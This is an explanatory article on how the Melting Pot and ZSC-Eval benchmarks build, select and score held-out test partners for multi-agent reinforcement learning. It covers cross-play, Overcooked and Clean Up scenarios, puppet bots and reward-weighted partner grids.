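# Held-out test partners for multi-agent AI: how Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval build, select and score them

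## Why agents must be tested with partners they have not trained with

Multi-agent artificial intelligence deals with programs, called agents, that act alongside other programs or people. Examples include a self-driving car on a public road and a coding assistant that shares a project with another company's assistant. An agent usually learns its behaviour among a fixed set of partners and then has to interact with different ones. To find out whether the behaviour carries over, researchers keep some partners, called *test partners*, out of training and use them only for evaluation. Two benchmarks, Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval, provide ready-made pools of test partners, which they build in quite different ways.

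### Learning among other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its *policy* maps what it has observed so far to probabilities over its possible actions. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in one play of the game, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. When several agents learn in the same game, each one's return also depends on what the others do. In a two-player game with a shared reward, let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected return when policy $\pi_1$ plays with policy $\pi_2$. The *best response* to $\pi_2$ is the $\pi_1$ that maximizes $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Nobody can compute it exactly outside very small games, so researchers approximate it by training an agent with a partner whose policy stays fixed.

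The easiest way to give an agent training partners is *self-play*, in which it trains with copies of itself, or a group of agents trains only with one another. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and poker, but it has a weakness in cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this weakness with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

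A pair trained in self-play soon settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, say the fourth, and earns 1 every time. Neither player gains by switching, because the best response to a partner who pulls the fourth lever is to pull it too. A second pair, trained separately, settles on the seventh. When a player from the first pair is matched with a player from the second, they earn nothing. Across many runs, players from different pairs match about one time in nine, for an expected return of 0.11. They would all earn 0.9 if everyone chose the lever that pays 0.9, but self-play doesn't settle on it because two players who train together can earn more with one of the other nine.

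Pairing agents from separate training runs is called *cross-play*. The score for two trained pairs $A$ and $B$ averages over who sits in which seat:

$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A^1,B^2) + J(B^1,A^2)\right]$$

The gap between average self-play and cross-play scores measures how much agents rely on conventions that only their training partners share. Hu and colleagues trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own and give each other hints. The top score is 25. One standard method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

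Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule several designers should choose if their agents must work together in games nobody can specify in advance, and the designers can agree on the rule but on nothing else. This is the strict form of *zero-shot coordination*, and it assumes that an agent's unfamiliar partners were also built to work with strangers. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may be anyone. Many researchers now use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. In *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the task is to train one agent that cooperates with partners it has never met, including people, without further training. In this wider sense, the choice of test partners matters more because the learning rule no longer determines who they are.

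An agent can also score well in cross-play and still play poorly with people. When Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots, the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points and lost all its lives in 85% of games. The same bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed (the number that starts off the chance events in training). The other bot, which had trained with a partner whose colours were randomly relabelled, averaged 15.75 with people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether seeds are a fair stand-in for independent programmers who all use this relabelling method, called Other-Play. Across eleven variants of the code, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. These results suggest that seeds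 are a fair stand-in for the strict problem, but the test did not cover partners who follow some other rule.

This problem does not arise in every game. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports self-play driving agents whose cross-play results closely match their self-play results across five seeds. The problem can also affect agents that do not learn a game from scratch. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave large language models a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must name the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can look. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the sensible choice. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, switched the light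 on for a cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, both models treated their own code as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model often match each other's choices in two-player games without communicating, though much less reliably in teams. Newer models have not steadily improved at the guessing game, and GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

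### Overcooked, and the first trials with people

Much of the evidence on how agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners comes from a cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that have used it since. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving point. All reward is shared, and each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The 2019 version has five kitchens. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks bump into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit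 favours cooks who hand onions across the counter instead of walking round it.

Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They used one half to train a model that imitates human moves, for agents to practise with. They used the other half to train a second such model, the "human proxy", which they kept for testing, so this early experiment already had a held-out test partner. Self-play agents did very well with themselves but drastically worse with the proxy. Agents that had practised with the first human model did much better with the proxy than self-play agents did.

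Sixty people, recruited online, then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with a human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play-style agents in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people can adapt to an odd partner and the human proxy could not. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, and they waited for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

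Nobody had run into this problem in Go, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the difference between an opponent and a teammate. In their toy competitive game, the program's expected score against a perfect opponent is 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative version, its expected score is 8 points, but it gets 1 when its human partner blunders. There is also a theoretical reason. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable. It therefore does not matter which of them self-play finds, at least against an optimal opponent.

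Why agents fail with strangers in Overcooked is still open to argument. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that many fail simply because a stranger leads them into situations they have never seen. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that started from positions collected in games between different agents, but neither group trained with a stranger.

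| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions, rather than clashing conventions, cause most of the failure. That explanation fits Forced Coordination very well. It fits Coordination Ring less well, because 60% of the gap remains there even though cross-play scores doubled. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely, so the newer result is some evidence against their view. For anyone deciding whether an agent is ready for use, the cause of the failure matters less than the fact that it did not show in the self-play score.

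### New partners as a test set

Researchers in supervised learning faced a similar problem long ago. A program that learns to name the objects in photographs can memorise its training photographs, score perfectly on them and fail on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some photographs out of training and report the score on this *test set*. Reinforcement learning researchers were slower to adopt this practice. One practical reason, according to Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, is that labelling another photograph takes little work, whereas building another test environment takes about as much as designing a computer game.

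Games with several players make new tests easier to build, because for any one player the others are part of the environment. Whether a pot is full when a cook reaches it depends on the other cook as much as on the rules. Fixing the policies of all but $m$ of a game's $N$ players leaves, mathematically, an $m$-player game whose environment includes the fixed players' behaviour. Different fixed players therefore create a different game on the same map. A designer can make a new test by training a new cook and leaving the kitchen unchanged, and most of this work is automated.

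The analogy with photographs is imperfect because test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs. There is no natural collection of partners to split in this way, so someone has to decide which unfamiliar partners to test with. Varying the map instead of the partner does not avoid this problem. In a foraging task, Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents trained on many maps coped well with new maps but still performed worse with new partners.

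The choice of test partners also depends on the players' incentives. In a purely cooperative game such as Overcooked, everyone gets the same reward, so a stranger can do harm only through clumsiness or misunderstanding. In a *social dilemma*, each player has its own reward, and actions that benefit a player individually leave everyone worse off when all the players take them. Leibo and colleagues use road traffic as an example in *Melting Pot* (2021), the post that announced the benchmark: every car has an incentive to get its passenger there as fast as possible, and the road clogs up when all of them act on it. In a dilemma, a stranger may understand an agent perfectly and exploit it. A pool of test partners for dilemmas therefore needs some selfish ones, and an agent's willingness to cooperate can lower its score.

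### The two benchmarks

DeepMind released Melting Pot in July 2021 with 21 games and over 85 test situations for two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 test situations. The games range from pure competition to shared reward, and most have mixed motives. For example, players in Clean Up earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone stops picking to clean the river. Developers may train agents in the games as much as they like, but they have no access to the bots that will fill some of the player slots at test time.

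A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first released ZSC-Eval in 2023, and Wang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in December 2024. It tests only cooperation, in nine Overcooked kitchens and a Google Research Football scenario where three attackers, one of them the agent under test, face a defender and a goalkeeper. Here too, agents can train on the game itself but not with the test partners. To give these partners their own preferences, Wang and colleagues add bonuses or penalties for particular events to the ordinary reward.

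Both benchmarks are vulnerable to *train-test leakage*, in which knowledge of the test partners shapes the agent being tested. This can happen when the test bots are published or when the agent's training partners are made by the same method as the test partners.

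## What Melting Pot withholds, and how a scenario is put together

Melting Pot divides each of its games into a world and the players in it. The world, or *substrate*, is the map, the objects on it and the rules by which they move and interact. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, can train only on the substrate. The withheld bots, which DeepMind trained in advance, form the *background population*. In a *scenario*, which is used only for testing, bots from the background population take some of the places in a substrate and focal agents take the rest.

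### From training to test

An agent starts training without knowing the rules of the game, and has to learn by playing what its actions do and which of them earn reward. It sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, mostly in front of it, as coloured pixels. Leibo and colleagues leave the method of training to the developer. For example, agents may see one another's rewards and observations while they learn, but a policy that depends on this information will do badly in the scenarios, which don't supply it. Developers may also invent their own training partners, and have good reason to, because agents that learn only with one another will be ready for the bots only if they happened to try similar behaviour during training.

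Training produces a population of policies rather than a single agent. In the benchmark's own experiments, seven agents learn together in a seven-player game. The test is meant to compare learning methods by the populations they produce.

The agents cannot update their policies once the test begins, but they can still adapt their behavior within an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps by default in the 2021 version. For example, an agent can watch its companions for a hundred steps and then treat generous ones differently from selfish ones.

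The substrate is the same in training and in the test, so a poor score cannot come from an unfamiliar map or new rules, but it can come from unfamiliar positions that the bots bring about. Gessler and colleagues explained most of the failures in Overcooked this way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to agents built on large language models, which act out situations such as haggling and workers' collective action in ordinary language. The contestants faced unfamiliar settings as well as unfamiliar players, so either could cause a low score.

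### Who counts in the score

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a substrate with $N$ places. A vector $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ of ones and zeros records who sits where: $c_i = 1$ if place $i$ belongs to a focal player and $c_i = 0$ if it belongs to a bot. Let $m$ be the number of ones. The focal population $f$ and the background population $g$ are both probability distributions over policies. For each place, the evaluator draws a policy $\pi_i$ independently from

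$$h_i = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ g & \text{if } c_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average return of the focal players:

$$\bar{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c_1 R_1 + c_2 R_2 + \cdots + c_N R_N}{m}\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect when the chosen policies play together, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the evaluator's draws. Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots' rewards from the sum. Suppose three focal players and four bots share an orchard, and $\mathbf{c} = (1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$. If the focal players eat 60, 30 and 0 apples and each bot eats 10, the score is 30. It would also be 30 if each focal player ate 30 apples, or if the bots ate none.

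Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure partly because it works in every game in the suite. The total reward of all players would not work in a purely competitive game, where it is always zero. They acknowledge that the score does not reflect how the focal players divide their reward. In one of the harvesting games, agents could learn to take turns in the best spots, but the fairer division would not raise their score. Harm to the bots does not lower the score either, although an evaluator can measure it separately.

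Drawing focal players independently can break up a division of labour that worked in training. For example, seven agents might train together in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and settle into fixed jobs in which two only clean and five only eat. This works well in training because all seven are always present. If the evaluator then fills four focal places with separate draws, in which the same agent can come up more than once, the chance of drawing no cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%, and the chance of drawing fewer than two is about 68%. If the other three players never clean, the orchard fails in many of these episodes. In a scenario with three focal places and bots that do all the cleaning, there is a 64% chance of drawing at least one cleaner who isn't needed.

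Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed jobs. They compare a developer to a manufacturer of self-driving cars, who cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The share could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalled its cars. The manufacturer can't count on a particular car being present to do a particular job. An agent should therefore be able to do any of the jobs, and the group should divide them up on the spot.

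A division of labour that agents settle during the test can be quite simple to arrange. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the hand-written Clean Up program in the winning entry of a 2023 competition. Its agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others go off to eat. All the agents follow the same instructions, so it doesn't matter which of them the evaluator draws. The evaluation penalises only a division of labour that agents settle before the test.

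### Majority, minority and copies

A scenario is in *resident mode* when focal players outnumber bots and in *visitor mode* when bots outnumber focal players. The 2021 version also has scenarios with equal numbers of each. Resident scenarios usually test whether focal players keep cooperating with each other when a few unfamiliar bots are present. Visitor scenarios often test whether an agent can notice how the majority does things and fit in.

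Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours, illustrates the difference. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of the field that colour occupies, so everyone gains if the players settle on a single colour. They disagree about which, because a player earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The four cannot turn the field red, and trying would only slow ripening for everyone, so they should plant green. In a resident scenario from the 2021 version, a single bot keeps replanting berries in green among a focal population that prefers red, and the focal players should zap it with a beam to stop it. A policy that always gives way to green planters, or always fights them, therefore fails in one of the two scenarios.

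Trivedi and colleagues stress that a population needs to do well in both modes because its developer does not know how many of its members will be present. Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can be ruinous in many, such as taking too much of a shared resource. Smith and colleagues borrow terms from evolutionary game theory to describe the two modes. A resident scenario with uncooperative bots tests whether a cooperative majority can resist invasion by a selfish minority. A visitor scenario with cooperative bots tests whether a newcomer can recognise and adopt the majority's customs.

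Visiting seems to be harder than being a resident. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the competition entries on 51 scenarios that Trivedi and colleagues had labelled with sixteen features, including reciprocity, forgiveness and whether the focal agents were visitors. Entries tended to score lower in visitor scenarios, as one would expect, since a resident plays mostly with companions from its own population. Some features can't be separated, however. Teaching and sanctioning, for example, occur in exactly the same scenarios, so it is impossible to determine from these scores which of them made a scenario difficult.

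The 2021 version also has a test without bots, called *universalization mode*, in which the evaluator draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every place. Leibo and colleagues explain it with the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" The imagined Clean Up population with fixed jobs would do badly whichever policy was drawn, because seven eaters would let the river fill with dirt until the apples stopped growing, and seven cleaners would leave the apples on the trees. An actual example is Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players have to keep two food-producing chains of reactions going. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning method designed for games with several players, did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly when one policy filled every place. Some of them had evidently specialised and were relying on others to do the rest.

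The universalization test needs no withheld partners, so a developer could run it during training, and it would then not measure how well agents generalize to strangers. Leibo and colleagues kept it to diagnose failures. Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor modes in the Melting Pot 2.0 protocol, and their list of Clean Up scenarios doesn't include it.

### Roles in version 2.0

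Melting Pot 2.0 added substrates and scenarios, as well as full support for games in which players differ. The first version fully supported only games in which all players had the same kinds of observations and actions. In 2.0 each player has a *role*, which can determine what it sees and what it can do. Roles can also give players different preferences. By default, eight players in Allelopathic Harvest prefer red berries and eight prefer green.

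To handle this, Agapiou and colleagues replace the single substrate with a *substrate factory*, a function $F$ that takes a list of roles $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, r_2, \ldots)$ and returns a game with one player for each role listed. Developers can use the factory freely and train agents for every role it supports. The focal population becomes a set of distributions, one for each role, and the evaluator fills each place by drawing from the distribution for its role.

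The developer knows $F$ during training but not the list of roles in the test, the number of focal players or the bots. Melting Pot 2.0 therefore withholds the make-up of the group as well as the partners. For example, in the scenario with twelve planters of green, all four focal players prefer red, whereas in a default training game half of all players would prefer green.

### Clean Up in nine kinds of company

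Clean Up shows how much a change of partners can alter a game whose rules stay the same. Seven players earn 1 point for every apple they eat, and the apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in a river near the orchard. According to *Clean Up*, the documentation for a port that keeps the original settings, an apple regrows with a probability of at most 0.05 per step, and growth stops once dirt reaches a threshold of 0.4. Players earn nothing for cleaning the river, and they have to leave the orchard to do it because their cleaning beam reaches only three squares. They can also zap one another, which takes the victim out of the game for 50 steps.

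A group can fail because nobody cleans or because too many players clean and leave ripe apples uneaten. Agapiou and colleagues put the best number of simultaneous cleaners at two. They list nine scenarios, and the last column of this table is based on their reasoning about what should score well, not on a measured best response.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | What the bots do | What should pay for the focal players |
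|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever others do | Eat and never clean |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably together |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Alternate 200 steps of cleaning with 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Alternate in the same way, but eat first | Clean while the bots eat, and don't retaliate early on |
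| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | Have at least two players clean some of the time |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others do | Have at least three players clean some of the time |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least three others do | Have at least three players clean some of the time |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Clean when at least three others do | Get the bots started, then only eat |
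| 8 | 6 | 1 | Cleans for the first 200 steps, then only if others do | Clean enough to keep the bot at it |

Focal players need opposite strategies for the altruists and the free riders. Among four altruists, focal players waste any time they spend at the river, since the bots already keep the apples growing and rarely eat them. A focal population that has learned to do its fair share of the cleaning therefore loses points. Among three free riders, focal players who never clean soon run out of apples, so they have to clean even though the free riders will take some of the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal players clean at the same time, which makes the apples grow so fast that the free riders can't finish them before the cleaners get back to the orchard.

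The turn-taking bots test whether an agent judges its partners too early. If the bots clean first, the agent may take them for altruists and keep eating, although they will stop cleaning after 200 steps. If they eat first, it may take them for free riders. An agent that responds to a first betrayal by never cooperating again would then refuse to clean for the rest of the episode and miss the chance to take turns. A fixed schedule doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that eats for 200 steps and then cleans for 200 fits perfectly with bots that clean first, but with bots that eat first, it eats and cleans at the same time as they do.

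The reciprocators clean only if enough other players do. If a single bot needs two other cleaners and two focal players clean, the bot joins them, making three cleaners, one more than ideal. An agent that has learned to leave whenever more than two players are cleaning then goes back to the orchard. The bot now sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and one cleaner is too few to keep the apples growing well. For the 2021 version, Leibo and colleagues concluded that the focal players should accept three cleaners as the least bad option. Agapiou and colleagues instead recommend that one focal player clean alongside the bot. By the bot's stated rule, that works only if the bot keeps cleaning for a while after the second focal player has left.

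If two bots each clean only when three others are cleaning, three focal players have to start. One of them can then return to the orchard, because each bot still sees the other bot and two focal players cleaning. With only one such bot, it is less clear that the focal players should recruit it. Two focal players cleaning without it already make the ideal number, whereas recruiting it takes three and results in four cleaners.

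According to the description, at least three focal players must clean once at the start, but only two focal players join the five bots in this scenario. If the bots start cleaning anyway, each sees four others cleaning and has no reason to stop. The focal players can then eat for the rest of the episode, as they would among altruists.

No fixed split of time between cleaning and eating can be best in all nine scenarios, since the altruists reward agents that never clean and the free riders make cleaning necessary. An agent has to respond to what the others do, and a simple rule can work well. In the hand-written program that Trivedi and colleagues describe, one of the two cleaners leaves for the orchard after seeing at least two other players in the water within the last 20 steps, and the other leaves after seeing three. Both also leave if they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, and they come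 back when they run out of apples. This rule would correctly send both cleaners off to eat among altruists and keep them cleaning among free riders.

The same rule would fail with the reciprocator that needs two other cleaners. As soon as the bot arrived, the first cleaner would count two others in the water and leave, and the bot would then stop too. To avoid this, an agent needs to know whether the others would keep cleaning without it. It cannot learn this by counting cleaners, because a reciprocator that is cleaning looks just like an altruist until its partners leave.

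## Making test partners by rewarding chosen events

Ordinary training in Clean Up is unlikely to produce a bot that cleans the river exactly when two other players are cleaning it, because the game rewards players only for apples. Getting such a bot requires rewarding something else, as both benchmarks do. Their designers choose events in the game, such as zapping a player or fetching an onion, attach a reward or penalty to them, and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes the total reward. Wang and colleagues point out that this takes much less work than programming a partner's behaviour by hand.

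Melting Pot designers choose a behaviour first, then look for rewards that will produce it. For ZSC-Eval, the designer instead lists events and possible rewards, and a program trains a partner for each combination, whatever behaviour results.

### From an idea to a bot

A Melting Pot substrate registers an event whenever a player interacts with another player or the world, for instance by eating an apple. An event can also depend on who was involved or where the interaction happened. Leibo and colleagues use these events to make a background population in three steps, which they call specification, training and quality control.

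Specification means turning an idea of the bot's behaviour into a reward function. The bots have an easier learning problem than the focal agents, which get only pixels and the game's own reward. A bot could earn a point for every bit of dirt it removes, whereas a focal agent has to learn that a clean river eventually leads to apples.

In some games, the extra rewards only make a bot competent. In Capture the Flag, bots earned 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying their flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it, and lost 25 when the other team made a capture. In other games, the rewards give a bot a particular style. King of the Hill normally pays a team for every step in which it controls a hill in the middle of the map. Leibo and colleagues instead gave some bots 1 point for knocking an opponent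 out of the game while their own team held the hill. Bots trained this way with V-MPO, a standard learning algorithm, ambushed opponents where they re-enter the game. Focal agents then have to run for the hill as soon as they appear.

Leibo and colleagues also wanted to test for a skill that no available training method could produce. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players must each guard one and trust the other not to strip the trees. To make trustworthy partners, Leibo and colleagues penalized bots for stepping on invisible tiles down the middle of each room. The bots learned not to cross this line, and each guarded its own entrance and harvested its own half sustainably. Such a bot looks like a reliable partner to a focal agent, even though it has only learned to stay on its own side of the room.

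Designers can also skip the special reward and pick bots that already behave as required. For the version 2.0 scenario in which twelve bots plant green berries, Agapiou and colleagues chose bots that planted green more often than the others in a wider set.

The main choice in training a bot is which other agents it trains with. The bot has to maintain its behaviour among focal agents that nobody has trained yet, and it may fail to do so if it learns only among bots like itself. The focal agents' score would then partly reflect the bot's failure to generalize. Leibo and colleagues therefore include some bots that are likely to resemble the future focal agents. In Running with Scissors, a game in which two players gather rock, paper or scissors before a showdown, they trained specialists in each of the three alongside "free" bots that received the ordinary game reward. They usually leave such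 bots out of the final scenarios, since they include them to give the specialists realistic practice.

Training partners can also shape a bot's behaviour without any special reward. In Territory: Rooms, Leibo and colleagues trained some bots on the ordinary reward alongside others rewarded for being extremely destructive. The bots on the ordinary reward became fairly aggressive too, and the test pairs focal agents with these fairly aggressive bots. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, bots that trained with fixed cooperators and defectors learned to look for partners who were collecting "cooperate" tokens. A focal agent can exploit this habit by misleading them about its own choice.

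The designers test each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some of which trained with it and some of which did not. They reject any bot that doesn't pursue the event it was trained to pursue. This test can catch a rock specialist that collects paper, but it cannot establish that the bot will behave the same way with every focal population, and it doesn't measure how difficult the scenario is.

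### Puppets

Some behaviours are hard to express as a single reward. For these, Leibo and colleagues train a network to carry out several simple goals on command and write a short program that gives the commands. They call the result a *puppet*.

The network receives its current goal as a list of zeros with a single one in it. With two goals, $g = (1,0)$ might mean "clean" and $g = (0,1)$ "eat". It converts $g$ into a learned set of numbers $e(g)$, which it feeds, together with what the bot sees, into a component with memory. It then computes several policies $\pi_z$ and blends them:

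$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e)\, \pi_z(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the bot has observed, $a$ is an action, and the weights $\alpha_z$ depend on the goal and add up to one. The network learns how to blend the policies, rather than the designers assigning one policy to each goal, so cleaning and eating can share common skills such as walking around obstacles.

During training, the goal changes at random intervals and the bot earns reward for following the current one, so it practices switching goals in the middle of an episode. Agapiou and colleagues report that each goal has its own *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come. Each goal needs its own because a spot beside the river is worth a lot to a bot that has to clean and very little to one that has to eat.

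In the test, the program chooses the goal by if-then rules. For the reciprocators in Clean Up, the rule is to clean if enough other players are cleaning and otherwise to eat, so the network itself never has to learn reciprocity. For a partner that takes turns, the program would only need to track time.

Simple rules can describe unforgiving partners. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma game, each bot in one group cooperates until partners have defected on it twice, then tries to defect in every encounter until the episode ends. Bots in a "hair-trigger" group do this after a single defection. Once a bot starts defecting, it does so against everyone it meets, including other bots, which then start defecting too, so after one or two betrayals the whole population can soon be defecting. Leibo and colleagues think a focal agent should probably cooperate until just before the end and then defect, when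 no time remains for retaliation. An agent could therefore score highly by learning when the episode ends, which is not the kind of social skill most people would want from it.

### Partners from a grid of preferences

Wang and colleagues start from the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal amounts to maximizing some total reward. If that is right, they can describe the partners an agent will meet in use as a collection of reward functions, and train partners on a sample of them. One player, the *behaviour-preferring partner*, receives

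$$r_w(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \phi(s_t, a_t)^\top w$$

where $r$ is the game's reward at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the game and $a_t$ lists the actions of all players. The vector $\phi$ has an entry for each event on a list, which shows whether that event has just occurred, and $w$ gives the bonus or fine for each. If fetching an onion has a weight of −20 and nothing else has a weight, the partner receives the ordinary reward minus 20 for every onion it fetches.

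Wang and colleagues limit $w$ in two ways. No weight may be larger than 20 in either direction, and at most three may differ from zero, which is meant to rule out very odd behaviour. They keep $r$ in the formula so that the partner has a reason not to sabotage the task. In Overcooked, the weights come from a short menu:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Put an onion, dish or soup on the counter | 0 |
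| Pick up an onion, dish or soup from the counter | 0 |
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Put an ingredient in the pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Deliver a soup | −20, 0 |
| Stay still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Move | 0 |
| Order reward | 0.1, 1 |

The last row seems to scale the game's own reward, although the formula adds that reward in full. If the row does scale it, some partners value a delivered soup at only a tenth of what the other cook does. The weights for staying still are small but apply at every step, so over a game of 400 steps a partner could earn up to 40 points by not moving, the same as for delivering two soups if each is worth 20.

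For the football scenario, Wang and colleagues' toolkit documentation gives passing, shooting and catching the ball a weight of −5, 0 or 1 each, and scoring a goal a weight of 1 or 5. A partner can have at most three nonzero weights, and the goal weight is always one of them, so at most two of the other weights can be nonzero. There is one way to have no other preference, six ways to have one and twelve ways to have two. These 19 combinations, with two possible goal weights each, make 38 partners. The list includes every combination that the menu and the limit allow, rather than a random sample.

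For each $w$, two players learn together from scratch. The partner receives $r_w$ and its companion receives the plain game reward $r$. Each learns independently using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Wang and colleagues want the pair to reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could get more reward by changing its policy alone. The companion would then be a best response to the partner, so one training run would yield a test partner and an example of how to play well with it.

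PPO only approximates such an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues expect the approximation to work because the partner's reward still encourages it to complete the task, but this is less certain when the penalties are large. Joint training also gives each partner just one companion, so it can learn arbitrary conventions on top of its preference, as self-play agents do.

Wang and colleagues then discard every partner that cannot deliver even one soup with its companion, which leaves up to 194 candidates per kitchen. This filter tests only whether the pair can deliver a soup, so a partner that ignores its preferences can remain a candidate. Melting Pot's quality control, by contrast, rejects a bot that ignores its assigned event.

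### A cook who won't fetch onions

Suppose a partner pays a fine of 20 for every onion it takes from the dispenser and has no other special preference. Assume also that a soup needs three onions and earns 20 points, as in the original Overcooked game, and that the partner values this reward in full. Its earnings from one soup depend on how many of the onions it fetched:

| Onions fetched by the partner | Shared reward | Partner's fines | Partner's total | Other cook's total |
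|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | −40 | −20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | −60 | −40 | 20 |

The partner scores highest when the other cook fetches all the onions. Fetching some itself could help the pair make more soups, but each onion is a third of a soup, so it brings in about 6.7 points on average and loses the partner 20. If nobody else fetches onions, the partner does better to make no soup than to lose 40 points on each one. It still gains from every delivery and gets no penalty for collecting a dish, filling it or serving the soup, so training should produce a cook that does everything except fetch onions.

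Its best response is to bring all three onions and leave the serving to the partner. Suppose bringing an onion to the pot takes 8 steps, getting a dish and serving a soup takes 15, and there are enough pots that nobody has to wait for soup to cook. An ego agent (the agent under test) that only brings onions can fill a pot every 24 steps, and the partner can keep pace. If the ego agent does everything itself, each soup takes 39 steps. If it learned in training to add two onions and leave the last one to its partner, it could wait beside the pot for the rest of the game.

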